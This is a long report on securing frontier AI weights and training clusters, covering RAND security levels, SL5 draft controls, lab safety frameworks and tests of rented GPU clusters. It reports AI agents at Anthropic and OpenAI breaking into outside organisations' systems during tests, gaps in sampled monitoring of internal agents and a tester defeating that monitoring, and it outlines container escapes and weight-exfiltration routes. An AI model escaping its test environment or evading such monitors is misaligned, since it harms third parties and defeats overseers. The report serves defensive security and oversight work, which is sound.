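SC-7(10) requires hardware that physically limits traffic leaving an enclave, so that an intruder who already controls servers inside would take too long to send the weights out, even if nobody noticed. The lab tests the limit by trying to get data out. If the limit were the 50 gigabytes a month that RAND suggested for SL5 in 2024, testers would check that all the routes out together carry no more than about 19 kilobytes a second on average.

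The draft gives no figure for the limit. Thiergart and colleagues leave each lab to set its own, based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects, and they list the right threshold as an open question. An inspector could confirm that a limit exists and works, but would have no common number to compare it with. The method also relies on the weights being much larger than the output that legitimately has to leave. A lab can widen that gap by shrinking the output, for instance by sending only a model's answer without its intermediate reasoning.

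Hardware needs a different kind of test, because a chip may arrive with protections that don't work. SR-5(2) requires the buyer to assess equipment before accepting it, and the draft specifies what to check on a sample of AI chips:

- The server that houses the chip cannot read its protected memory.
- The chip can produce a valid cryptographic proof of its identity and software.
- The chip rejects firmware (its built-in, low-level software) that lacks the proper signature.

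These checks give clear results and are good at finding a flaw that every chip shares, but they are much worse at finding sabotage of a single chip. If someone has altered one chip in a shipment of 10,000, a random sample of 100 has a 1% chance of including it.

AC-3(2) guards against an insider acting alone by requiring two authorized people to approve any operation on the weights. At least one must be a custodian with the highest level of vetting. A lab can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it without the other. The draft doesn't prescribe a test, but a lab could check the control by having one person try the operation alone. Two colluding employees could still bypass the control, and NIST suggests rotating the duty to make that harder.

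The controls on poisoned data are the least reliable. All outside data first goes into a staging area, physically separate from the lab's internal systems, where software screens it for attempts to corrupt a model. People then review the material the software flags, or a sample of it. An inspector can verify that the staging area exists and that nothing bypasses it. But Thiergart and colleagues call robust detection an open research problem and judge the best available defenses insufficient against sophisticated attackers, so a lab could comply with every control on incoming data and still train on poisoned material. They want labs to record which version of the detector screened each dataset, so that labs can rescreen it when detectors improve.

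### Why the SL5 list starts with buildings, chips and staff

The Task Force wants frontier labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It wants them to prepare so that a lab that decides it needs SL5 can switch within six months, but it doesn't ask them to operate at that level now. (*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that hosts the project, gives three to six months.) The Task Force mainly has in mind a lab close to automating AI research, whose models would then be worth more for internal use than for sale.

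Adding shielded walls to a finished building is harder than changing login rules, which a lab can do in weeks. Operators are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars building AI data centers, and IAPS thinks these sites are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers.

The draft's building rules borrow from ICD 705, the US intelligence directive on rooms where people handle the most sensitive classified information. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a complete enclosure. Wireless devices are banned, and windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals that can reveal what it is processing, so the racks that hold the most sensitive models need shielding that weakens those signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

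Chips have even longer lead times. A manufacturer has to design security features into the silicon before production begins, so a lab has to ask for them years before it can buy the chips.

Staff vetting takes time because labs would have to build something close to the government's clearance system. Everyone would fill in a disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances, and the lab would screen them again every 13 to 18 months, depending on which of five levels they held. Only people at the highest level could enter a protected area without an escort, and even they could not enter alone. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough without the government's help. They also question how much assurance the building rules provide if a lab's own security chief certifies compliance, as the draft proposes. Classified national-laboratory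 machines already have cleared staff, so they may well be ahead of every private site on vetting.

The Institute for Security and Technology writes that current best practice at frontier AI organizations does not reach SL5, and that on the default path labs will probably automate AI research before they reach it. The SL5 Task Force plans to build a prototype SL5 data center with frontier labs, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, an undated notice from the research training program MATS. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program on hardware, software, personnel and facilities. Like the Task Force, Nevo includes malicious modification and sabotage among the threats, as well as theft.

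### Unsolved problems: chips and training at several sites

Commercial AI chips don't yet meet the draft's requirements. An SL5 chip must protect the weights even if an attacker controls the server it is plugged into. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, this protection depends partly on a secure area in the server's main processor. The threat models for commercial chips also exclude physical attacks on the hardware.

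Even if a chip checks that each operation is on an approved list, an attacker who controls the server may be able to arrange harmless operations in an order that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and describe two possible remedies. The first is for the chip's firmware to accept only approved sequences of operations. The second is to combine many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these cannot leak data, alone or together. The second doesn't need the manufacturer's cooperation, but it makes the lab's software harder to write. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether either remedy will work for ordinary training, or whether suitable chips will be available in time.

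Training across several sites is also difficult because each weight enclave has to stay within one facility, and enclaves must not have a direct network connection to one another. Anything above the outgoing limit has to travel on encrypted disks. A full set of gradients for a trillion-weight model would take up about two terabytes at 16 bits. At 50 gigabytes a month, exchanging it once would take more than three years, whereas clusters normally exchange gradients at every training step. As a speculative example, Thiergart and colleagues suggest training in which sites synchronize once a day by physically moving disks.

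The industry is moving toward linking data centers instead. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects data centers at separate sites with dedicated fiber so that they can work on one model in near real time. They warn that attackers could intercept traffic on these links. The SL5 draft does allow encrypted long-distance links for the wider development network, with two encryption devices from different suppliers in series so that a flaw in one supplier's device doesn't expose the traffic. The draft also leaves open whether even this would stop the most capable states. If it would, the rule against linking enclaves might be stricter than necessary. Otherwise, a lab that wants SL5 may have to fit a whole training run into one facility.

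### A secure data center for finished models

RAND's design for a secure inference data center avoids most of these difficulties because it is only for inference, which means running a finished model to answer queries. It divides the facility into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, devices that physically carry data in only one direction. Each component has only the features it needs, so there are fewer places for flaws and it is easier to prove mathematically that the critical components do what they should.

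RAND thinks that operators could build such a center today with proven technology, and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. This assessment is more optimistic than RAND's 2024 view that SL5 was not yet possible, but it applies to a center with a much narrower purpose.

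The design depends on features that training lacks. Operators can load a finished model once and check it against a hash, which they can't do with weights that are still changing. A mathematical proof applies only to the software and hardware it describes. An inference center can keep both fixed for long periods, but engineers often change training code to repair a run or try a new method, and each change could invalidate the proof.

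Training clusters also take in different data from inference centers. An inference query is usually short, and a harmful one doesn't alter the weights. Training takes in enormous amounts of outside material, all of which can influence the model, and a data diode does not filter out poisoned text. Repairs are also more urgent during training, because one failed machine may stop an entire run, while an inference center can often send queries to another server. Strict limits on who may enter the building would slow those repairs.

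RAND intends the design to protect a model's integrity as well as its secrecy, but it can do so only once the model arrives. If someone tampered with the training run, the center would be protecting a model that already had a backdoor.

### What existing standards leave out

NIST has not yet published a standard specifically for AI data centers. In a July 2026 NIST draft, Guo and Tomlinson write that established standards, guidelines and best practices for securing these facilities in particular are lacking. The draft is a threat analysis meant to inform later guidelines, so it has no requirements for a facility to meet. NIST took public comments on it until September 25, 2026.

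*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, surveyed widely used standards, including SP 800-53, SOC 2 and ISO 27001. It reached a similar conclusion, that many of their controls still apply to AI data centers but the standards were not designed with AI training in mind.

Conventional security concentrates on inspecting data as it enters or leaves a facility, using firewalls and similar devices. In a training cluster, however, most traffic flows between chips inside the building. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the fast networks linking these chips have no points where defenders could inspect traffic, and that ordinary monitoring tools may not cope with the volume. Responding to an alarm is also unusually expensive because pausing a run to investigate wastes computing time, so an operator may be reluctant to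 stop a run on suspicion alone.

The Foundation for American Innovation found that existing standards don't adequately cover the integrity of checkpoints or access to them. It also found no shared vocabulary for events such as checkpoint manipulation or the sabotage of a training run. Without agreed terms, two companies may record the same kind of incident under different headings, or one may treat it as a routine fault.

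The Foundation for American Innovation considered only data centers with one owner and one user, so its findings apply best to a lab's dedicated site. Guo and Tomlinson also consider shared clusters, where several customers may use parts of the same chip. An attacker there might read data that an earlier job left in memory, or break out of a virtual machine, the software partition that separates customers on one server, and reach another customer's training data or weights.

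Renting whole machines, known as bare metal, removes some of these risks but adds another. A customer with full control of a server may be able to plant malicious code in the firmware that starts it. Such code can survive replacement of the operating system and the disk, so it could remain for the next customer. A lab that rents bare metal therefore depends on how well the provider checks machines between customers.

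Guo and Tomlinson mention two other integrity problems. Researchers have shown that an attack that disturbs a GPU's memory can alter a model and make it much less accurate. Defective chips, which manufacturers' tests sometimes miss, can also produce wrong results without reporting an error. A lab that sees a model behaving oddly may therefore have trouble telling whether the cause is sabotage or a defective chip.

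The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from the SP 800-53 controls for high-impact systems and adding an overlay, as RAND and the Task Force have done. It also recommends that operators protect checkpoint storage as one of their most privileged systems and isolate the management network. Guo and Tomlinson suggest that a person give final approval before a model is deployed and that operators use confidential computing more widely. They also want automatic, continuous logs that trace data from its arrival to its effect on the weights, because conventional audits capture only a moment in time.

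### What a certificate attests

Cloud companies often advertise their security with audit reports and certificates. These answer a different question from a security level, as the table shows.

| Claim | Who checks it | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | An independent accounting firm | The company's controls met a set of professional criteria, either on one date (Type 1) or over a period of months (Type 2) |
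| ISO 27001 certificate | A certification body | The company has a system for identifying and managing security risks, within a scope that it defines |
| FedRAMP High authorization | An independent assessor and the US government | A cloud service meets a demanding set of SP 800-53 controls and may hold federal agencies' most sensitive unclassified data |
| RAND security level | Nobody in particular | The system is likely to stop a given class of attacker from stealing the weights |

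A SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate shows that an independent auditor has examined how a company manages security. Neither measures how likely the company is to withstand an attack by a criminal syndicate or an intelligence service. Customers also need to check the scope, because a certificate that covers a provider's buildings and staff may not cover the software that assigns jobs to machines. The certificate remains valid even if a customer leaves its own storage open to the internet.

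FedRAMP High is more informative because the government sets the list of controls. It still falls well short of SL5, because Impact Level 6 includes FedRAMP High and the Task Force's standard adds requirements to Impact Level 6. Meeting FedRAMP High doesn't guarantee SL3 either, since a cloud service can meet its requirements while a customer gives all its researchers full access to the weights.

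In comparisons between facilities, these documents are most useful as evidence of a minimum level of organization. A neocloud with a recent SOC 2 Type 2 report has at least had an outsider examine its controls over several months. A university cluster without one may have weaker controls, or may never have had a customer ask for a report.

### What the law requires

Developers have some legal duties to protect their models, but the main rules let them set much of the standard themselves. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's 2025 code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, asks each signatory to define the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state, much the same groups as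 in RAND's SL3, though the code doesn't assign numbered levels.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also from 2025, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer or modification. As enacted, the law set no minimum security level and did not require an outside security audit. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also relies on a plan that the developer writes.

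Governments have been stricter in other industries. RAND has studied how compliance regimes in the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors enforce security standards, to see what the AI industry could adopt.

Some laws may get in the way of stronger security. SL5 depends on closely monitoring people with access to the weights, but Thiergart and colleagues list California's privacy and background-check laws and Illinois's law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, as possible obstacles. A lab in San Francisco might have to vet and monitor its staff less closely than SL5 requires, or move the work to another state.

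## What frontier labs report about their own security

Most of what the public knows about security at frontier labs comes from the labs themselves. They publish safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to handle more capable models, and system cards, which describe the tests and safeguards for each new model. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months. These documents show which attackers a company is trying to stop and some of the measures it uses, but seldom in enough detail to determine a particular cluster's security level.

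Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and the company published a 186-page risk report in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog rud.is, covers the part of the report about protecting weights. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the GPT-6 Astra model needs stronger safeguards, and the technology news site SiliconANGLE reported some of those measures in August. Nevo assessed Google DeepMind's framework in 2025, and Meta and xAI published frameworks that year.

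| Company | Documents | Attackers | Measures named | RAND's levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026), risk report (August 2026) | Criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with new attack methods | Ten controls, including limits on outbound data and two-party approval | SL4, as a recommendation for the whole industry |
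| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025), announcements on Astra (August and September 2026) | Hackers who want the weights, and the model itself | Restricted network and tool access, encryption of weights | Its own "High" and "Critical" thresholds instead |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 (February 2025) | For models that could help cause mass casualties, professional opportunists but not crime syndicates or insiders | A level to reach | SL2 for those models |
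| Meta | Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Hacking and theft in general | Access for a small group of staff | None |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Motivated attackers without state backing | General security standards | None |

The last three rows record what the companies promised in 2025. They are a poor guide to current practice because Google DeepMind has since revised its framework and California law now requires the largest developers to publish one. OpenAI's 2025 framework also disappointed Nevo, who found no commitment to concrete security measures even for models that would make chemical or biological terrorism more likely. Anthropic publishes much more detail, which makes its security easier to discuss but doesn't show that its security is better.

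### Whom Anthropic is trying to stop

Anthropic calls its current protections ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3, and first applied them in May 2025. The name resembles RAND's SL3, but the standards differ. Anthropic says it aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Under the 2025 policy, those attackers included criminal gangs, terrorist groups, hacktivists, corporate spies, employees and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. The policy excluded state programs that target Anthropic specifically and about ten other groups with state-level resources.

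In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its promise about employees by amending a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, where it had previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. It defined a sophisticated insider as anyone, regardless of skill, who had lasting access to the systems that process weights or could request temporary access. The standard therefore does not cover a researcher who uses those systems every day and decides to sell the model. RAND intends SL3 to stop such a person, so a lab could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

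Cloud companies are another difficult case because Amazon and Google supply machines that hold Anthropic's weights and also develop competing models. A team at either company that tried to copy the weights would be committing corporate espionage, which Anthropic aims to stop, but might also have physical access to the hardware. Whether Anthropic meets its own standard depends partly on how well those companies control their staff, which outsiders can't see.

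According to rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report still excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers that use new chains of zero-days. Anthropic also concedes that no frontier developer, itself included, is currently secure enough to stop them. Anthropic didn't put this in RAND's terms, but it probably means that no lab has reached SL4, the first level aimed at state operations.

Anthropic expects weight security to become harder because AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defenses are maturing. As the company closes off easier ways to copy a model's abilities, such as training another model on its answers, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. Anthropic also keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security is at different stages. Some of the clusters a frontier lab uses may therefore be noticeably less secure than others, and its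 newest rented site may be the easiest to attack.

### How the published controls work

Anthropic has limited the bandwidth of outgoing connections since it introduced ASL-3. Its public descriptions don't include a figure for the limit, so outsiders can't tell whether a thief would need hours or months to copy the weights. At 100 megabits a second, for example, copying two terabytes of weights would take about 44 hours, and a security team alerted at the start would have that long to respond. Unlike the yearly caps that RAND proposed for SL4, this kind of limit depends on somebody noticing the theft.

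Anthropic's clusters now also block all outbound traffic by default, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Programs inside can connect only to approved destinations. This removes most routes out, and the bandwidth limit slows a thief who gains access to one of the approved routes. The block also makes it harder for malicious software inside the cluster to receive instructions.

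In October 2024, Anthropic published plans to require two-party approval for access to model weights. An engineer would confirm the request on a physical security key, give a reason and get another employee's approval, then receive temporary access with as few permissions as possible. The company also planned research tools that work without direct access to the weights, much like the approved functions in RAND's SL3 benchmark.

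The time limit on access matters as much as the second employee's approval. Suppose an engineer needs the weights for two hours a week. If the engineer has permanent access, an intruder who takes over the account has 168 hours a week to copy them. Temporary access cuts this to two hours, or about 1%, unless the intruder can also get a request approved. Requiring a second employee's approval adds little if people approve requests out of habit.

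Software also needs access to model weights. A training job reads and writes them continuously, and a public service has to load them, so nobody can approve each operation. Anthropic reports that in 2026 it reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, but it gives no figures.

Several of the ten controls reduce the value of a stolen login. Staff use hardware security keys and approved devices. People with high privileges in the cloud systems have to log in again every hour, and those systems reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. An intruder who copied an active login from a laptop would have to act within the hour and go through an approved location. Staff computers run only software on an approved list, which stops most ordinary malware but is less effective against a harmful script running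 inside an approved programming tool.

The other controls restrict where cloud storage may be located, divide the network into segments, and collect logs centrally so that software can search them for anomalies. In 2024 Anthropic also planned to plant fake model weights. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open them, so an attempt to open them is a strong sign of an intruder.

Some of the 2024 plans would protect training runs from tampering as well as keep information secret. They included mandatory review of production code, scans of incoming software packages and records of where each package came from. An attacker would have to get past these checks to alter a training run through its software, but not to place poisoned text on the public web.

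AI agents now do much of the work inside Anthropic, so the company monitors them as possible insider threats. Most of this monitoring happens after the fact, when another model reads a sample of the transcripts. According to rud.is, as of the August report, one monitor, which sees only a model's output, read all the extended reasoning from common agent tools; a second, which also sees the instructions, read 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents but only 0.2% of most other tool-use traffic.

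At a sampling rate of 0.2%, an agent that had 100 suspicious exchanges would have an 18% chance of having at least one sampled, if the sampling is independent. Researchers then review about 50 transcripts a week by hand. The system did not cover all use. Anthropic learned of one group of unmonitored agents on a sensitive cluster only because an agent deleted a large number of jobs. At the end of August, Anthropic reported that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

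### From requirements to recommendations

Anthropic built its original September 2023 policy around what it calls if-then commitments. If a model crossed a capability threshold, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards, including against theft of the weights. Readers could therefore work out a model's required security from its abilities.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, weakened this connection by separating what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. In the current version, Anthropic recommends that the industry reach security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for any model that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new chemical or biological weapons. For its own models at that threshold, it promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

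The industry recommendations are stricter still for AI that can automate the work of large research teams. Even employees with the highest privileges, including the chief executive, should not gain much ability to cause a catastrophe by using a model or changing it without authorization. Anthropic therefore recognizes the danger from insiders whom ASL-3 does not cover, but it has not committed to stopping them unilaterally.

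Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what all developers do, because if one company paused to improve its security while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by the person who led the policy's rewrite, adds that some old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. Anthropic's argument has some force for security against states, since RAND concluded in 2024 that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach SL5.

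But the change also removes a check on the company. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that if-then commitments were supposed to settle in advance how a lab would respond to a dangerous capability. thezvi now expects a lab to change a threshold, or find a way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. The amendment on insiders is a warning, because Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month that it first applied the standard.

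Some commitments remain, but they depend on what competitors do. In one, Anthropic commits to delaying development if it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer thinks it has a significant lead.

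Anthropic's more ambitious security plans are now in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which contains public goals instead of binding commitments. *Previous goals* describes how one of them changed. In February 2026 the company proposed a small mock research environment under extreme security, including isolated networks. In April it promised a list of the necessary components, with rough costs and timelines, by May 15. In May it moved the deadline to September 30 so that staff could work on more immediate improvements. It also wrote that, after early discussions, it was skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

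Anthropic reported on October 19 that it had built prototype environments, mainly to measure how much productivity researchers would lose, but had not focused on matching physical security. It plans to run finished models in isolated environments "in the near future" but gives no date for training models in them. This fits RAND's view that a highly secure center for inference is much easier to build than one for training.

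### Security work in 2026

Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in April 2026. By its own account, its exposure was growing faster than its defenses. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and employees were using autonomous agents on a scale that its older access controls could not handle. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had returned by early summer.

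Anthropic says it gave up months of product development to improve its security, which is a much larger commitment than a general assurance. The effort is fairly good evidence that Anthropic took the problem seriously, though Anthropic is the only source for it. It is weaker evidence that the defenses now work.

The effort also missed an important area. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organizations' computers during tests in a misconfigured third-party environment. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. It has since built a classifier that stops an agent's escape attempts before they run, and moved high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, some until staff could check them by hand.

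OpenAI had to tighten security in its research clusters after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. It immediately stopped running frontier models there on jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided separately for each type of work whether it could resume. OpenAI writes that the changes caused great cost and delays to its research.

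Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused some frontier training while it strengthened isolation and monitoring. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, but it had turned them off for the test. Controls on a public product may therefore reveal little about controls in the cluster where researchers work on the same model. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI restricted Astra's network and tool access in testing and particularly emphasized encrypting the model's weights.

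In the Astra system card, OpenAI (2026) classifies the model as its first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws (zero-days) and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In 2024 RAND treated a large supply of zero-days as a mark of state attackers at OC4. A lab that trains a model like Astra has something close to that ability inside its own cluster. Criminals or insiders who gained full use of such a model might become more dangerous than RAND assumed, so the scores RAND gave those groups may now be too low.

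Anthropic's latest update, on October 19, adds goals for the security of the underlying computing platform and the physical security of data centers. Anthropic says it added these because it is building its own data centers and using more bare-metal machines, where the lab has to do security work that a cloud provider might otherwise do. Having its own site could mean fewer outside administrators, but at first Anthropic will have less experience running one than Amazon or Google.

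In its main hardening program, Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of an internal list by July 1, 2027. It thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If both dates are right, a model that Anthropic thinks warrants SL4 across the industry could exist before the company finishes improving its present defenses.

Anthropic has a prototype for detecting tampering with finished models. It checks whether a model's output comes from a specific set of weights, which could expose an attacker who swapped or altered the model, but it can't reveal a backdoor that was in the approved weights from the start. While developing the prototype, the company began to sign all internal traffic between its models and their users, and this has already caught one harmless fault. To detect manipulation during training, Anthropic plans to keep central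 records of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behavior by people or models, and it aims to have this in place by January 1, 2027.

### Outside estimates of the labs' level

In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, gave a rough estimate that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. A few of the most advanced might have been starting on parts of SL4, while some labs were much lower. Her estimate is informed, since she had worked with security staff from the companies, but she presented it as her own and did not describe any inspection. It is also well over a year old.

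Nevo, who had led RAND's work on the security levels, wrote in 2025 that no existing facility or security plan could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against top-priority operations by the most capable states. This is also expert judgment, and it rules out SL5 but does not show how close a given lab is to SL3 or SL4.

The nearest 2026 equivalent is Anthropic's concession about sophisticated insiders and states. It is credible about Anthropic's security because it is unflattering, but Anthropic knows much less about its competitors. The concession is consistent with Thiergart's estimate, since a lab that had finished SL2 and was working on SL3 could not stop those attackers either. However, Thiergart's project includes people from the labs, and RAND relied heavily on lab staff when it designed the levels, so agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than agreement among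 independent ones.

In one outside test, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its agents. According to rud.is, the tester found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The test shows that an outsider with access could find problems the company had missed, but it doesn't establish a security level for the model weights or for a training cluster.

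### What outsiders have been able to check

Labs have a reason to exaggerate their security, because customers, investors and regulators all prefer a lab that seems secure. They also have good reasons to withhold details, because an attacker would benefit from knowing the exact limit on outbound data or the cluster where a control doesn't apply. Readers often can't tell whether a lab left out a detail to protect itself from attackers or to seem more secure. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls in its August report and did not identify the six, so the exceptions could be trivial or could cover whole clusters.

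A company can also be wrong about its own systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic corrected an earlier risk report after it discovered that filters against biological misuse had been off for eleven months on its contractors' platforms. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logs that would have shown what they missed. These filters do not protect weights, but the case shows why a list of controls in a report is weak evidence that every control is running everywhere.

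The July disclosure raises a similar problem. Anthropic found the three break-ins only when it reviewed 141,006 test runs, after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complains that Anthropic did not fully answer whether those three incidents were the only ones. It also asks which internal systems a compromised model could reach, a basic question in judging how well a training run is protected.

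Anthropic has arranged some outside review, but none that would establish its security level. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February risk report about automated research, not the part about security. Anthropic's policy also provides for a third-party review about once a year, which checks whether the company followed its main procedures but does not judge the results. A full external review of a risk report is required only if the report covers a model able to automate AI research and Anthropic has redacted important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request one at other times, but thezvi notes that it had not done so for the August report.

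None of these reviews is an independent audit against a named security level, and Anthropic does not claim a RAND level in its policy. The estimates that the leading labs are around SL2 or SL3 are based on expert judgment and the companies' own accounts. Anthropic has recently promised to give embedded outside evaluators deeper access to its models and internal information. It plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support such access and protect the evaluators' independence.

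## What tests of rented GPU clusters found

Outsiders know much more about rented clusters than about the labs' own, because anyone can rent GPUs and inspect the cluster from the inside. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, does this for ClusterMAX, its rating of companies that rent out GPUs. From April to July 2026, its staff extensively tested 32 clusters from 25 providers, and on August 30 they published the security results ahead of the ratings. In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) report that they could see information about other customers, take control of machines from inside a container and, at one provider, run code in a second customer's account.

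### How SemiAnalysis tested

The testers had the same access as an ordinary customer, usually to at least four machines. They used a program to compare the cluster's drivers, firmware and other software with the oldest versions listed as safe in the makers' public bulletins. This check takes a few minutes, and SemiAnalysis had done little other security testing in earlier rounds. This time the testers also looked for other customers' systems and checked whether known flaws could be exploited. They interviewed providers and customers about practices they couldn't see from a customer's account, such as how a provider reinstalls machines before passing them to the next customer.

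None of the flaws was new. The testers worked from public descriptions, some more than three years old, with help from AI models that had their normal safety restrictions. The best closed models refused much of the work, so the testers wrote most of the code by hand or with openly available models. An attacker might therefore need no more skill or money than those in RAND's OC2 class, whom RAND already expected to do well against flaws that have patches.

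SemiAnalysis told the providers what it had found and gave them 90 days to make repairs before it published. When a provider was slow or hostile, SemiAnalysis told that provider's customers and investors. Nanos and colleagues say they verified each repair themselves or received written confirmation of it before the deadline, so many of the faults may no longer exist.

The providers supplied the clusters and knew who would test them, which gave them a reason to fix problems first. At least one didn't, and said it had left out a network key because it was rushing to hand over an unfinished cluster. SemiAnalysis sells research on this industry and gains attention from alarming results. It leaves nearly all the faulty providers unnamed, so outsiders can't check most of the cases, and it doesn't report how many of the 25 providers had each fault. The cases are detailed enough to be credible, but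 they don't establish the "most" in the title.

### What customers could see of one another

The testers found metadata through exposed management controllers, poorly separated networks, storage servers that didn't enforce permissions properly, and monitoring dashboards. This metadata described other customers' systems rather than the contents of their files.

On InfiniBand, the fast network between machines, operators use keys to control which machines can see each other and who can change the network's settings. One provider had created a separate partition for the testers but left the default partition active. The testers could see 532 machine names and network endpoints, including some that belonged to other customers, and did not probe further. At another provider, they could see 80 machines, although a connection test between their own four failed. Anyone who stole a single key from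 that provider would have had full control of every machine in the cluster.

The figure of 532 may be older than the other results. Nanos and colleagues write that a provider's marketing team twice asked them to remove or rephrase a sentence about visible endpoints. The team said that the sentence could hurt the brand and that engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the sentence, but its test of that provider dates from November 2025.

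Another provider ran one monitoring system for all its customers. The testers' dashboard at first showed another customer's machine alongside their own four. After the provider corrected the display, the testers found that the dashboard's access key could still read every customer's logs and measurements. Those customers included banks, telephone companies, AI research institutions and the country's national intelligence agency. The data showed how busy each GPU was, the names of some projects and how many requests some AI services received.

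A thief could learn from metadata which company is using which machines and when a large job is running, and could then concentrate on those machines. The same information would also help someone who wants to disrupt a training run, though nobody can run a model from metadata.

### Escaping from a container

Customers usually run programs in containers, which package a program with the software it needs. Containers on the same machine share its operating system. A virtual machine has its own operating system, and software called a hypervisor separates it from other virtual machines on the same hardware.

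In 2025 the security firm Wiz publicized a flaw in the Nvidia software that gives containers access to GPUs. A customer could use it to take full control of the system running the container. Nvidia released a fix, but SemiAnalysis found that the attack still worked at multiple providers in 2026. In the cases it describes, the container was inside a virtual machine, so the testers took over only that virtual machine. Nanos and colleagues also list escapes from virtual machines among their results but describe none in detail.

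*Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes container escapes that affected Replicate and DigitalOcean. The two Wiz researchers worked with both companies and Nvidia on the repairs, and they advise against using containers as the only barrier between customers. SemiAnalysis reached the same conclusion from its own tests a year later.

### How one mistake reached other customers

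In the most serious case, a provider used software called vCluster to give several customers what looked like separate Kubernetes clusters, but the customers still shared the same machines and main Kubernetes control system.

The testers could see the names that other customers had given parts of their systems. They then found software more than two years out of date, poorly enforced limits on traffic between customers, and, on every machine, a control program that anyone on the internet could reach. Together, these faults offered three possible routes into another customer's account. The testers built a working attack for one route in an afternoon and used it to run code in a second account, which the provider had set up for the demonstration.

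One of the real customers on that cluster sold access to open-weight AI models. An intruder could have read the questions people sent to those models, and might have been able to change the answers, without stealing or altering any weights. Some programmers let AI agents run commands without asking, so an altered answer could have led an agent to run harmful code on a programmer's computer. The provider fixed the problem after several reminders over a few months, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following its maker's advice.

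vCluster, the company that makes the software of the same name, confirms the main facts in *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026). It had advised the provider before SemiAnalysis published, so it knew the case directly, but it also sells the kind of isolation it recommends. vCluster says that giving each customer a separate control system doesn't stop a program from escaping onto a machine that two customers share. Preventing that requires giving each customer separate machines or virtual machines, on a separate network.

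The table compares four ways of dividing a cluster.

| Arrangement | What customers still share | What one fault can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Containers on shared machines, with one control system | Operating systems, GPU drivers, the scheduler and cluster-wide tools | Potentially every customer on the cluster |
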